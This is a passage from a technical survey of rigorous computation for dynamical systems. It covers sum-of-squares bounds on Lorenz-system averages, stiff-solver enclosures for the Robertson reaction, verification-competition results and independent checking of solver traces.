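Each choice of V also gives an equation between averages. With ⟨ ⟩ for a long-run average, four simple choices give:

- V = x²/2: ⟨xy⟩ = ⟨x²⟩
- V = z: ⟨xy⟩ = b⟨z⟩
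- V = z²/2: ⟨xyz⟩ = b⟨z²⟩
- V = y²/2: ⟨y²⟩ = r⟨xy⟩ − ⟨xyz⟩

A square cannot have a negative average, so ⟨x²⟩ − 2⟨xy⟩ + ⟨y²⟩, which is the average of (x − y)², is at least zero. Substituting the four equations turns this into ⟨z²⟩ ≤ (r − 1)⟨z⟩. The average of a square is also at least the square of the average, so ⟨z⟩² ≤ (r − 1)⟨z⟩. Finally, ⟨z⟩ cannot be negative, because b⟨z⟩ = ⟨x²⟩. Hence

⟨z⟩ ≤ r − 1 = 27.

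The bound of 27 on the time average of z can't be lowered, because z stays at 27 at the two nonzero equilibria. On simulated chaotic trajectories z averages about 23.5, so the bound is about 15% too high for them.

The whole argument fits into one auxiliary function, V = [x²/10 + y² + (z − 27)²]/144. With this V, at every state,

z + f·∇V = 27 − [(z − 27)² + (3/8)(x − y)²]/27.

The square bracket is a sum of squares, so the right-hand side never exceeds 27. Since V is never negative, the mean of z over the first T time units is at most 27 + V(start)/T for any finite T. On Makino and Berz's starting box, V is at most 2.29, so the mean of z over the first 100 time units is at most 27.03 for every trajectory from that box, even though the trajectories' individual positions become uncertain long before then.

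### Searching for auxiliary functions by computer

For most quantities, nobody can guess a good V. If f and Φ are polynomials, a computer can search for a polynomial V whose coefficients make U as small as possible while S = U − Φ − f·∇V is never negative. Deciding whether a polynomial is ever negative is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general method.

Sum-of-squares optimisation requires S to be a sum of squares of polynomials, as in the example above, which is a stricter condition but easier to check. To check it, write S as mᵀQm, where m is a vector of monomials such as 1, x, y, z and x², and Q is a symmetric matrix. S is a sum of squares exactly when some such Q has no negative eigenvalues. Finding that matrix together with the smallest U is a semidefinite program, which is a convex optimisation problem, so any local optimum is also global.

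Goluskin (2018), in *Bounding averages rigorously using semidefinite programming*, applied this method to the Lorenz system. He bounded the averages of all eighteen monomials in x, y and z, up to degree four, that are unchanged when x and y both change sign. A solver's output usually violates the constraints by small margins, so it does not by itself prove a bound. Goluskin therefore used interval arithmetic to enclose the true optimum, and solved some of the smaller problems exactly.

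All eighteen averages are at least zero, and the resting point at the origin attains this minimum. Seven of the upper bounds, including the new result ⟨z³⟩ ≤ (r − 1)³, are sharp, meaning that a trajectory attains them, here by staying at a nonzero resting point. The bound on ⟨x²z⟩ is too high by at most three parts in ten million. The other ten averages seem to be largest on the system's shortest periodic orbit, and Goluskin's bounds exceed their values there by less than 1%.

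These ten need polynomials of higher degree. For ⟨y²⟩, whose value on the shortest orbit is 83.68, a quadratic V gives a bound of only 523. Degree 4 lowers the bound to 90.6, degree 6 to 84.2 and degree 8 to 83.7. At degree 10 it rises to 83.9, because interval arithmetic has to allow for more error in a larger problem.

### How close the bounds can come

Tobasco, Goluskin and Doering (2017) proved in *Optimal bounds and extremal trajectories for time averages in nonlinear dynamical systems* that auxiliary functions can, in principle, give upper bounds arbitrarily close to the largest long-run average of Φ on any trajectory. The result assumes that f has continuous derivatives and that the trajectories stay in a closed, bounded region.

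The proof replaces each trajectory with a probability distribution μ, which gives the fraction of time the trajectory spends in each part of the region. This distribution is invariant, meaning the flow leaves it unchanged. Equivalently, f·∇V averages to zero under μ for every smooth V. The task is then to maximise the average of Φ under μ, where μ can be any invariant distribution.

One can enforce invariance by adding the average of f·∇V under μ to that of Φ and minimizing the total over V. If μ is not invariant, the total can be made arbitrarily negative, so only invariant distributions remain candidates for the maximum over μ. A minimax theorem then allows the order to be reversed, so that V is chosen before μ. For a given V, the best μ puts all the probability on a state where Φ + f·∇V is largest, and that largest value is the auxiliary-function bound.

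Tobasco and colleagues illustrated the theorem with ⟨z⁴⟩, which is about 592,827.338 on the shortest periodic orbit. As the degree of V rose from 4 to 12, the computed bound fell from 635,908 to 592,827.344. They also showed how to use a nearly optimal V to locate the extreme trajectories. On such a trajectory, the average gap between Φ + f·∇V and its upper bound must be tiny. Since the gap is never negative, it can be large for only a small fraction of the time. With the degree-10 polynomial, any trajectory whose average of z⁴ is as large as on the shortest orbit must spend at least 99.97% of its time in a thin region around that orbit.

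The theorem allows any smooth V, but the computer searches only for polynomials that satisfy the stricter sum-of-squares condition. Tobasco and colleagues warned that these bounds need not become sharp. *Computation of attractor dimension and maximal sums of Lyapunov exponents* (Parker and Goluskin, 2025) uses a version that does converge as the polynomial degree rises, provided the conditions apply only on a bounded region with a suitable polynomial description.

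Even a sharp bound must cover the most extreme trajectory, which may never be observed. In *Bounds for deterministic and stochastic dynamical systems using sum-of-squares optimization*, Fantuzzi, Goluskin and colleagues (2015) encountered this problem with the van der Pol oscillator, which has an unstable resting point at the origin and a stable cycle around it. The best lower bound on the mean of x² + y² over all trajectories is zero, because one trajectory stays at the origin. They obtained a bound within 1% of the true value on the cycle by imposing the inequality only outside a circle around the origin. Another way is to add random noise and then reduce it towards zero.

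Excluding unstable trajectories is harder for the Lorenz system. The nonzero equilibria lie outside the attractor, so a tight enough invariant set could exclude them. But the unstable periodic orbits are part of the attractor, and every chaotic trajectory eventually passes arbitrarily close to them.

### Growth rates, dimension and peaks

A Lyapunov exponent is the long-run average of the rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate. Parker and Goluskin add a unit vector to the state, pointing from one trajectory to a neighbouring one. The separation rate at any instant depends only on the state and this vector, so the time-average method can bound the exponent. They bound sums of exponents in the same way. These sums measure how fast small areas and volumes grow.

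Their other approach is to look for a function that is at least the square of the separation and grows no faster than e^(2Bt). If such a function exists, tiny separations on every trajectory grow no faster than a constant times e^(Bt). B is then a proved growth rate, unlike the λ in the horizon rule.

The proved rate can be much higher than the typical one. For a chaotic Duffing oscillator, Parker and Goluskin estimate an exponent of 0.158 on the attractor, but their upper bound for all trajectories is 0.888. The bound is sharp to four digits, because a small unstable periodic orbit in the middle of the attractor attains it. At a rate of 0.888, each additional digit of starting accuracy would extend the horizon by 2.6 time units, compared with 14.6 at a rate of 0.158.

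Sums of Lyapunov exponents also bound the dimension of an attractor. The Lyapunov dimension is the number of exponents one can add, starting with the largest, before the sum turns negative, plus a fraction for the next one. On a chaotic Lorenz trajectory the exponents are about 0.906, 0 and −14.57, so the dimension is 2 + 0.906/14.57, or about 2.06. At the origin they are 11.83, −2.67 and −22.83, which gives 2.40. A bound that covers all trajectories therefore can't be below 2.40. For the Duffing oscillator, Parker and Goluskin obtain a bound of 1.816, which improves on an earlier bound of 1.991 derived by hand. The dimension on the chaotic attractor is about 1.44.

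Their largest example has six variables and describes frictionless motion in three dimensions. Including the directions and areas, the optimisation problems had between 12 and 26 variables. The method with unit vectors ran out of memory on some of them, even with three terabytes. The other approach gave bounds sharp to four digits for nearly all the sums, and the rest followed from known relations between the exponents. The calculations used ordinary double precision, so proving the bounds would still require interval or exact arithmetic.

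An average can be small even if the system occasionally reaches a dangerous peak. In *Bounding extreme events in dynamical systems over an infinite time horizon*, Sehnalová and Korda (2026) estimate the largest value a quantity can ever reach from a given initial set, without knowing in advance that the trajectories stay bounded. They map all of space onto a hemisphere whose edge represents infinity, and compress all future time into a finite interval. They then find the highest reachable level by repeatedly halving the range of possible levels, testing each time whether any trajectory can reach a chosen level.

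For the van der Pol oscillator started at (½, ½), the distance from the origin approaches its maximum only as time goes to infinity. Sehnalová and Korda's method gave an upper estimate of 2.926, about 3% above the simulated value of 2.833. In another example, one variable follows x′ = x² and becomes infinite in finite time, and the estimate correctly stayed infinite at every degree they tried. Both systems have only two variables. Sehnalová and Korda call their results numerical estimates because they did not verify the solver's output.

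### Tucker's proof that the attractor exists

For decades nobody could prove that the Lorenz equations have a strange attractor, which is a chaotic attractor with a fractal structure. A trajectory that looks chaotic up to time 10,000 might still settle into a very long periodic cycle later. In the 1970s, mathematicians constructed simplified "geometric" Lorenz models and proved that these have a strange attractor. The proofs did not cover the original equations, and Steve Smale included that problem in his 1998 list for the next century. Warwick Tucker solved it with a computer-assisted proof in *A rigorous ODE solver and Smale's 14th problem* (2002). As Graça, Rojas and Zhong (2018) explain in *Computing geometric Lorenz attractors with arbitrary precision*, Tucker showed that the original system behaves like a geometric model and so has a strange attractor.

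Tucker studied only the points where trajectories cross the plane z = 27 on the way down. The return map takes each crossing point to the next. Tucker covered part of the plane with small rectangles and enclosed the trajectories from each of them until they returned to the plane, splitting any box that stretched too much. Every trajectory came back inside the covered region. The next return starts from the same region, so a verified computation of a single return confines the crossing points to that region forever.

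He also proved that the region consists of curves, and that the return map contracts distances along each curve and stretches distances across them. The region therefore can't contain a stable cycle, because points on different curves tend to separate.

Galias and Tucker (2010), in *Validated study of the existence of short cycles for chaotic systems*, computed such a region with 14,518 boxes, each 1/128 wide. This cover does not need more boxes as time goes on, unlike a cover of the states reached from a starting box. The return-map calculation does not record where a trajectory started, so it merges all the pieces that land in the same box. The result holds for all time, but it cannot show where a trajectory from a particular start will be.

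The hardest part was the slow passage near the origin, a resting point that some trajectories on the attractor approach arbitrarily closely. Near it, distances from the origin grow along one direction at a rate of 11.83 and shrink along the other two at rates of 2.67 and 22.83. Suppose a trajectory enters a small cube of half-width h around the origin, at a distance d from the surface of states that flow into the origin. Its distance from that surface grows as d·e^(11.83t), so it leaves the cube after about ln(h/d)/11.83 time units. This time grows without limit as d shrinks to zero, so a step-by-step solver could never finish.

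The trajectory's exit point is much better behaved, because by then the more slowly decaying coordinate has shrunk by a factor of about (d/h)^0.225, which tends to zero as d does. Tucker therefore stopped the solver whenever a box reached the cube, changed to coordinates in which the motion is nearly linear, calculated the exit directly, then restarted the solver. If a box straddled the surface of states that flow into the origin, he cut it along that surface, and the two pieces left in opposite directions.

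### A flowpipe and a barrier certificate on the same problem

The Laub–Loomis model uses seven variables to describe a network of enzymes. Unlike the Lorenz system, it has a stable resting point, so both kinds of bound work well on it. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) presents results from a friendly competition between verification tools. The tools had to prove that x₄, which starts near 2.4, stays below 4.5 for 20 time units, or below 5 for the largest starting box.

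Four tools computed flowpipes, which is another name for reachtubes. Their enclosures of x₄ at time 20 had these widths:

| Half-width of starting box | Width of x₄ at start | JuliaReach | Ariadne | CORA | DynIbex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.019 | 0.029 | 0.042 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.031 | 0.21 | 0.060 | 2.07 |

Starting from the largest box, JuliaReach proved in 0.9 seconds that the width of x₄'s range shrinks from 0.20 to at most 0.031. Nearly all of DynIbex's width of 2.07 is therefore overestimation, even though DynIbex split the starting box and took half an hour.

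PRoTECT, a tool that searches for barrier certificates by sum-of-squares optimisation, took 4.4 seconds for each box. Its certificates show that x₄ never reaches the unsafe level, even after the first 20 time units. But they don't give the width of x₄'s range at time 20, so a controller that requires x₄ to within 0.05 at that time needs the flowpipe.

Barrier certificates are sometimes slower to find. On another competition problem, two coupled van der Pol oscillators over seven time units, JuliaReach took 0.4 seconds and PRoTECT took 338. PRoTECT's certificate also satisfies the required inequalities only to within 10⁻⁷, because the underlying solvers were numerically unstable. It would need an exact or interval check to count as a sound proof. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that justifies every step by formal logic, certified the largest Laub–Loomis box only up to time 0.1, in 23 million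 proof steps.

### What cannot be computed

The matrix Q in a sum-of-squares problem has one row for each monomial of degree at most half that of S. With three variables and degree 10, Q has 56 rows. With the 26 variables of Parker and Goluskin's largest problem, it would have 3,654 rows at degree 6 and 169,911 at degree 10, unless symmetry reduced the number. Models of fluids can have far more variables, so bounds on their averages need additional methods.

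No algorithm can decide, for every system of differential equations, whether a trajectory ever enters a given region. Mathematicians have constructed differential equations that simulate a general-purpose computer. The state encodes the program and its memory, and the trajectory enters a certain region if and only if the program halts. An algorithm that could always decide whether this happens would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible. So any method that never gives a wrong answer about unbounded time must fail to answer for some systems. Sehnalová and Korda conjecture that, similarly, no algorithm can produce upper bounds that converge to the true peak value for every polynomial system.

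Long-run statistics can also be impossible to compute. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, cite one-dimensional systems that a computer can simulate step by step but that have no computable invariant distribution, meaning one that a program can calculate to any requested accuracy. *How to lose at Monte Carlo* (2019) gives a simple system in which even the typical long-run statistics are non-computable, so averaging over many simulations cannot reliably find them. For the geometric Lorenz models, however, Graça and colleagues proved that a program can compute the attractors, and the long-run distributions of typical trajectories on them, to any accuracy.

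Braverman, Grigo and Rojas also proved that adding a little random noise removes the obstacle. For almost every noise level, it is possible to compute every long-run distribution of the noisy system that cannot be split into simpler ones. With Gaussian noise there is only one such distribution. *Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure* (2015) recounts that, if the map is easy enough to integrate, the computing time at a fixed noise level grows only polynomially with the number of digits required.

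Noise helps because a non-computable system has to store information in ever smaller differences between states, and noise of size ε erases differences much smaller than ε. Each coordinate can then hold only about log(1/ε) bits. Braverman, Rojas and Schneider (2019), in *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems*, show that the memory needed to compute the long-run distribution grows only polynomially in log(1/ε) and in the logarithm of the number of digits.

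However, noise can make a worst-case guarantee impossible. Gaussian noise has no largest possible value, so if it acts on all three Lorenz variables, the state will eventually leave the ball of radius 39.25 and any larger ball. It is then more useful to estimate how rarely this happens. A guarantee for all time requires a proved limit on the size of the disturbance, like the D that increased the ball's radius to 39.75.

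## The Robertson reaction: stiffness and tiny time steps

Trajectories in a stiff system come together, some of them extremely fast, unlike those in the Lorenz system, which move apart and so make enclosures grow. A sound solver can still spend hours on a stiff system, even when the solution curve has almost no features.

The usual test case is a chemical reaction that H. H. Robertson described in 1966. Three substances have concentrations x, y and z:

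x′ = −αx + βyz

y′ = αx − βyz − γy²

z′ = γy²

Substance X slowly turns into Y. When two molecules of Y meet, one of them turns into Z, and when Y meets Z, the Y molecule turns back into X. In the 2026 competition that Geretti and colleagues describe, every run started from x = 1 and y = z = 0 and had to reach time 40. The constant α was 0.4, and there were three settings for the other two:

- mild: β = 100, γ = 1,000
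- middle: β = 1,000, γ = 100,000
- stiffest: β = 1,000, γ = 10,000,000

### A fast motion inside a slow reaction

In the stiffest setting, y rises from zero until its production, 0.4x, balances its loss, γy². While x is still close to 1, they balance at y = √(0.4/10⁷) = 0.0002, which y reaches within about a thousandth of a time unit. After that, y changes only slowly as X runs out.

If y is slightly above its balance, each unit of excess raises the loss by 2γy, so the excess decays at a rate of 2γy = 4,000 per time unit. It shrinks by a factor of e every 0.00025 time units, but the solver has to follow the reaction for 40 time units.

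An explicit method calculates the next state from the speed at the current one. The simplest is Euler's method, which adds the step length h times the current speed. Each step multiplies a small excess by 1 − 4,000h. If h is larger than 0.0005, this factor is below −1, so the excess changes sign and grows with every step. At h = 0.0005, reaching time 40 takes 80,000 steps, although a few dozen well-placed points would be enough to draw the curve. Adapting the step length helps somewhat, because the fast rate is more precisely 2γy + βz, which falls to about 1,100 by time 40 if y stays in balance. About 30,000 steps are then enough.

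More elaborate explicit methods have similar limits, which is why *Numerical Solution of Initial Value Problems* (2024) calls them impractical for stiff equations. In *Transforming Stiffness and Chaos*, Scheffel (2024) tried an explicit fourth-order Runge–Kutta method on the Robertson equations with α = 0.04, β = 10⁴ and γ = 3 × 10⁷. It stalled near time 96 after more than 61,000 steps. An implicit method covered the whole interval in 118 steps, with an accuracy of 0.001.

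An implicit method uses the speed at the next state, which is still unknown, so it has to solve a system of equations at every step. But the implicit version of Euler's method divides a small excess by 1 + 4,000h at each step, so the excess shrinks for any step length h.

Stiffness depends on neighbouring solutions as well as the solution itself. One of Scheffel's examples is u′ = −300u + 300t + 301 with u(0) = 1. The solution is the line u = 1 + t, but neighbouring solutions approach it exponentially at a rate of 300. He calls a system stiff where its most negative local Lyapunov exponent is large in magnitude and the trajectory curves little. Chaos requires a positive exponent, and a system can have both positive and negative exponents, so it can be both stiff and chaotic.

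The Robertson reaction isn't chaotic, and the horizon rule sets no limit on it. What limits the horizon is the amount of computing.

### Why the rough enclosure fails

A sound solver cannot take long steps just by switching to an implicit formula. It still needs a rough enclosure of the solution over each step, and the basic test for such an enclosure fails on long steps when the system has fast decay.

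The equation x′ = −kx shows why. From x = 1, the solution falls towards zero and never leaves the interval [0, 1], so [0, 1] is a valid rough enclosure for a step of any length. Take h = 2/k. Starting from the single point 1, successive passes of the test give

[−1, 1], then [−1, 3], then [−5, 3], then [−5, 11],

and the guess keeps growing. Each pass allows the state to keep its fastest speed for the whole step, when in fact the speed falls with x. The overshoot below zero then produces upward speeds, which push the other end outwards.

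A better guess would not help. If the guess is [p, q], the test requires q to be at least 1 and p to be at most 1 − khq. When kh is greater than 1, p must therefore be negative. A negative p raises the smallest possible q to 1 + kh|p|, which lowers the largest possible p again, and no pair of numbers satisfies both conditions. The test can succeed only if h ≤ 1/k. In the stiffest Robertson setting, this limit on h is 0.00025 while the fast rate is 4,000.

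More Taylor series terms allow longer steps, but the step length is still proportional to 1/k. With terms up to order m, the test requires (kh)^(m+1)/(m+1)! < 1. For m = 20, this allows steps of up to about 8.7/k.

High orders also cause a problem, because a small error in the current state can produce errors in the Taylor coefficients that are much larger than the coefficients themselves. Van der Hoeven (2018) analyses this effect in *On high precision integration of stiff differential equations*. For a fast component with rate k, an error δ changes the nth coefficient by about δkⁿ/n!. On a solution that has settled down, the true coefficients are much smaller than this.

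### Partial repairs

*Validated Explicit and Implicit Runge-Kutta Methods* (Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot, 2016) develops validated implicit Runge–Kutta methods, with a way to bound the truncation error of any Runge–Kutta scheme and an interval method for solving the implicit equations. The competition tool DynIbex is built on such methods. They keep the implicit formula's damping, so old errors no longer grow from step to step, but the solver must still add a bound for the new truncation error.

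That bound can be far larger than the solution. Take implicit Euler on x′ = −kx, starting from 1, with kh = 10. The ordinary method returns 1/11, or about 0.09, and the true value is 0.000045. The exact relation is

x(h) = (1 − 50·x(s))/11,

where s is some unknown time during the step. Even if the solver had the best possible rough enclosure, [0, 1], it could only conclude that x(h) lies between −4.5 and 0.09. Higher orders reduce this error at a price. *Runge-Kutta Theory and Constraint Programming* (2018), which tests an implicit scheme designed for stiff problems on a model of an oil reservoir, puts the cost of a validated step of order p with n variables at about n^(p+1).

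Hermite–Obreshkov methods are much better at reducing the truncation error. They use Taylor coefficients at both ends of the step, which makes them implicit. *An implicit algorithm for validated enclosures of the solutions to variational equations* (Walawska and Wilczak, 2018) uses such a method to refine the result of an ordinary Taylor step. With ten coefficients at each end, the remainder is 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ times the Taylor remainder of order 20. For x′ = −kx with kh = 10, the Taylor remainder is about 20 times the size of the rough enclosure, while the Hermite–Obreshkov remainder is about a ten-thousandth of the enclosure's size.

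But the solver needs a rough enclosure before it can do any of this, and even the order-20 test has already failed at kh = 10. The gain for a fixed error tolerance is also modest. Walawska and Wilczak calculate that the method allows steps up to 53% longer at order 6 and 74% longer at order 16, and never more than twice as long.

Exponential enclosures change how the rough enclosure is computed. Rauh and Kersten (2021), in *Verification and Reachability Analysis of Fractional-Order Differential Equations Using Interval Analysis*, generalise an earlier method for ordinary differential equations. The earlier method starts from a guess that each component has the form x(0)e^(λt), with λ in some interval, and then improves the interval by dividing the component's derivative by its value. For x′ = −kx this quotient is −k whatever the guess, so a single pass gives the exact solution for a step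 of any length.

Coupled equations are harder because, if a slow component feeds a fast one, the formula contains the ratio of their exponentials, which becomes very large over a long step. The method therefore works best after a change of coordinates that nearly separates the components. Rauh and Kersten assume a system already proved stable. The division also rules out starting intervals that contain zero, so the method can't be applied in this form to the Robertson reaction, which starts with y = z = 0.

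If the logarithmic norm μ is negative, neighbouring trajectories approach each other. For Euclidean distance, μ is the largest eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2, where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of the speeds. For x′ = −kx, μ = −k. At each step, Zhang and Yap use μ to calculate a ball that encloses the trajectories, then intersect it with the usual Taylor enclosure.

However, to bound μ along the trajectories, the solver again needs a rough enclosure of the states they pass through. The logarithmic norm can then bound how sensitive the trajectories are to the starting point without shortening the step any further. Walawska and Wilczak credit this use of the norm to Piotr Zgliczyński, but a high-order test gave better results in their experiments.

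The value of μ also depends on the coordinates. In the stiffest Robertson setting, just after y has reached its balance, μ is about +830, which would allow distances to grow by a factor of e every 0.0012 time units, even though no eigenvalue of J is positive there. During the fast motion, an excess in y turns into an equal excess in z, which can increase the distance between two states by a factor of at most √2. A bound based on μ is much larger because it is calculated as if the initial growth rate continued. Zhang and Yap cite a theorem that, for any single matrix, some change of coordinates brings μ arbitrarily close to the largest real part of the eigenvalues, which is zero here. The solver has to find such coordinates and show that they still work as the state changes.

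Once fast components have settled down, their current values are useless for calculating high Taylor coefficients, so Van der Hoeven replaces these starting values with the condition that a high coefficient be almost zero. The steps can then grow in proportion to the elapsed time. He also describes a certified version of the algorithm, but had tried only the uncertified one, and only on simple examples. The analysis assumes that the fast part consists of separate decaying components, and the quickest version works poorly if their decay rates are close together.

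Walawska and Wilczak conclude that a general rigorous solver for stiff equations remains a challenge unless it uses extra knowledge of the system. The main obstacle is still finding a rough enclosure for a long step. They make an exception for solvers designed for strongly damped partial differential equations. The solver in *Rigorous C₁ integration of dissipative PDEs* (2026), for instance, calculates one bound that uses the damping and one that does not, then tests whether their intersection fits inside the guessed enclosure.

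For the Robertson reaction, a little algebra provides the extra knowledge. No concentration can become negative, because its rate of change is zero or positive whenever it reaches zero. The concentrations always add up to 1, so none can exceed 1. Therefore y′ ≤ 0.4 − γy², and in the stiffest setting y can never rise above 0.0002. These bounds hold for all time, so they give a rough enclosure for a step of any length. A general-purpose solver does not have them unless the user supplies them.

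### The 2026 results

The competition required the final width of x + y + z to be below 10⁻⁵. Participants tuned their tools to meet this target, so the step counts partly reflect the accuracy they chose. Each table cell gives results for the mild, middle and stiffest settings, in that order.

| Tool | Time in seconds | Steps | Final width of x + y + z, in millionths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariadne | 111 / 450 / 594 | 10,000 / 49,850 / 123,675 | 2.5 / 9.4 / 3.8 |
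| CORA | 151 / 239 / 310 | 16,501 / 22,494 / 25,960 | 5.8 / 8.8 / 8.3 |
| DynIbex | 831 / 5,589 / 6,432 | 13,949 / 114,836 / 147,066 | 9.6 / 7.9 / 7.6 |
| JuliaReach | 25 / 92 / 217 | 33,430 / 170,575 / 320,181 | 0.015 / 0.0011 / 0.00065 |
| KeYmaera X | 0.2 for all three | 326 proof steps | 0 |

The mild and middle settings describe almost the same slow reaction, with x and z following nearly the same curves. If y in the middle setting is written as Y/10, the equations for x and z become those of the mild setting, and the equation for Y is the mild equation for y with its rate multiplied by ten. JuliaReach still needed five times as many steps in the middle setting, and DynIbex eight times as many. The damping in DynIbex's implicit fourth-order method did not remove the need for short steps.

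Ariadne took 10,000 steps in the mild setting because the participants imposed a maximum step of 0.004 (40/0.004 = 10,000), so that count doesn't measure stiffness. In the other two settings, Ariadne chose smaller steps. If y stays in balance, the fast rate k averages about 620 in the middle setting and 1,550 in the stiffest. Ariadne's average steps there were 0.0008 and 0.00032, about half of 1/k in both cases. Steps of half of 1/k would have given only about 5,000 steps in the mild setting, so the cap was the tighter limit there.

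CORA handled the increasing stiffness best. Its step count rose by only 57% from the mild setting to the stiffest, where its average step was about 2.4/k. This is probably because CORA linearizes the equations around the current state and solves the linear system with a matrix exponential, which computes fast decay almost exactly.

At a fixed stiffness, the number of steps grows in proportion to the time horizon. This is much milder than chaos, where each equal extension of the horizon requires the starting accuracy to improve by the same factor. In the stiffest setting, though, k approaches 1,000 as X runs out. At two steps per 1/k, Ariadne would need two billion steps to reach time 10⁶, or about 110 days at its competition speed.

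### What the conserved sum proves

The width in the table is for the sum x + y + z, which stays at its starting value because the right-hand sides of the three equations add up to zero. KeYmaera X proved this in 0.2 seconds, for all time and for all values of α, β and γ, including negative ones.

The solvers' widths for this sum are therefore entirely overestimation. The sum is a convenient test of accuracy because its exact value is known. But a narrow range for the sum does not guarantee a narrow range for each concentration, because errors in x and z can cancel.

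The conservation proof also leaves most questions about the reaction open. If y stays in balance, about 2% of the material is still X at time 40 in the stiffest setting, compared with about 30% in the other two. The sum is 1 in all three settings, so determining whether x has fallen below 0.1 by then requires enclosing the trajectory or finding another argument. Because concentrations cannot be negative, the conserved sum does show that none of them ever exceeds 1. The much tighter limit on y came from a separate inequality.

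PRoTECT did not produce a result for this test, because its barrier certificates do not give the width of an enclosure at a particular time.

### Checking the enclosures

A mistake in the program that computes an enclosure can make the enclosure wrong. Geretti and colleagues report that the competition results passed an independent repeatability check, but a faulty program can produce the same wrong enclosure every time.

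Qian and Platzer (2026), in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, check a solver's output instead of its code. They have Taylor-model solvers export a trace of each step's polynomials, error intervals and the sets on which they are supposed to hold. A separate checker then verifies that each step's enclosure reproduces itself and that its end set fits inside the next step's starting set. If both conditions hold throughout, the whole enclosure is correct, however the solver found it.

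They illustrate a single step with x′ = x², a starting value z anywhere between 1 and 1.25, and a step length of 1/8. The proposed enclosure is z + z²t, with an error between −0.125 and 0.125. If the solution stays within this enclosure, interval arithmetic bounds its speed, and integrating that bound gives a new error between about −0.047 and 0.082. This lies inside the assumed range, so the step passes.

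Qian and Platzer wrote their fast checker in Lean, a language in which programs can include formal proofs, and proved that it only accepts correct claims. Its largest trace, for the stiffest Robertson setting, had 134,888 steps and 767 MiB of data, and took about 31 minutes to check on a computer with 32 GB of memory. The check confirmed that x + y + z stays within 10⁻⁵ of 1, which is far easier to prove with the conservation argument. But the trace also bounds x, y and z individually, and the checker can test other safety conditions against it.

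The 17 extracted traces came from three tools, run on problems from past competitions. All eight traces from Ariadne passed, and all nine from Flow* and JuliaReach failed. In eight of the nine failures, the first step did not reproduce itself.

Qian and Platzer caution that an enclosure may be correct even if the checker rejects its trace. It might contain every trajectory for a reason the checker does not consider, although they know of no such argument for these tools. To find out whether the enclosures were wrong, they looked for examples with a known exact solution.

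One uses x′ = x² with x = 1 at the start, whose solution at time 1/8 is exactly 8/7, or 1.1428571… The validated solver inside JuliaReach took five steps without a warning and returned the interval

[1.14285534, 1.14285536].

The true value lies above this interval by about 76 times its width. The error tolerance was loose, at 0.001, but a sound solver should respond to a loose tolerance with a wider interval that still contains the true value. In another example, Flow* reported a system as safe although its exact solution violated the safety condition by about 5 × 10⁻⁸.

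The errors are so small that an engineer with a reasonable safety margin might never notice them, but they mean that neither program's output can count as a proof without a further check. This caution applies to JuliaReach's Robertson widths in the table, because its trace for the mild setting, with almost the same number of steps, was rejected. Its traces for the Laub–Loomis model, where its enclosures had been the narrowest, were also rejected, while Ariadne's passed.

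Checking by pure logical deduction is far slower. Qian and Platzer also wrote a checker for KeYmaera X, which took between 459 and 528 seconds to check the first ten steps of each Robertson trace. At that speed, the longest trace would take about 80 days. The Lean checker is faster because it runs as compiled code, but its users must therefore trust Lean's compiler as well as the small core that checks proofs. The Lean checker also handles only polynomial equations and Taylor-model traces, so it cannot yet check results from CORA or DynIbex.

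## Oscillators, planets and accelerators: long horizons without strong chaos

In the Robertson reaction, doubling the time horizon roughly doubles the number of steps. The width of an enclosure can also grow roughly linearly with the horizon if no Lyapunov exponent is positive.

### How errors add up

Suppose a solver adds an error of width e at every step. In a direction with a negative Lyapunov exponent, the flow multiplies existing errors by some factor q below 1 per step, so a width w becomes qw + e. The width settles at e/(1 − q), where the flow removes as much width per step as the solver adds. For q = 0.9, this limit is 10e, however long the run lasts.

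In a neutral direction, where the exponent is zero, old errors do not decay, so n steps leave a width of about ne. The linear system on which Lohner tested AWA has exponents of −8 and 0. Its enclosure stopped growing with fixed steps, but Neumaier also reports a run with automatically chosen steps in which the width grew to about 5 × 10⁻⁹ by time one million. That is an average of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ per time unit, or a few dozen rounding errors.

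Errors grow faster when an error in one quantity causes an error in another. A small error in the energy of an orbit changes the time each revolution takes, so even a constant energy error gives a position error that grows in proportion to t. If the solver also adds to the energy error at every step, the bound on the energy error grows like t and the bound on the position error like t². The Lyapunov exponent is still zero, because powers of t grow more slowly than any growing exponential.

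When errors grow linearly with time, making them ten times smaller makes the horizon ten times longer, and when they grow like t², it makes the horizon about three times longer. In a chaotic system, the same improvement adds only 2.3/λ to the horizon. A long horizon alone is therefore a much weaker barrier than chaos, but only if the solver controls wrapping. Moore's rotating box has Lyapunov exponents of zero, yet using upright boxes still widened the enclosure by a factor of up to 535 per revolution.

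### Two coupled oscillators

A van der Pol oscillator gains energy when its displacement is small and loses energy when it is large, so it settles into a repeating cycle. One of the problems in the 2026 competition couples two of them with a spring of strength b:

x₁′ = y₁, y₁′ = (1 − x₁²)y₁ + b(x₂ − x₁) − x₁

x₂′ = y₂, y₂′ = (1 − x₂²)y₂ − b(x₂ − x₁) − x₂

The system has a stable limit cycle, a closed loop that nearby trajectories approach. The Lyapunov exponents are negative across the loop and zero along it, so in principle an enclosure could last indefinitely. Most of the tools still had trouble with the competition's horizon of only 7 time units, which is about one trip around the loop of a single oscillator.

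The starting set was wide. Both displacements could be anywhere from 1.25 to 1.55 and both velocities from 2.35 to 2.45, while b was an unknown constant between 1 and 3. The tools had to prove that the velocities stay below 2.75. Geretti and colleagues give these results:

| Tool | Time in seconds | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| JuliaReach | 0.4 | a Taylor-model run with no reported splitting |
| PRoTECT | 338 | a barrier certificate |
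| CORA | 571 | 13 subsets and two artificial guards |
| DynIbex | 1,028 | 363 runs |
| Ariadne | no result | too many splits |
| KeYmaera X | 6 | b fixed at 1, and only up to time 0.1 |

Their text also lists CORA among the tools that could not finish in a reasonable time, which does not fit the time their table gives for it.

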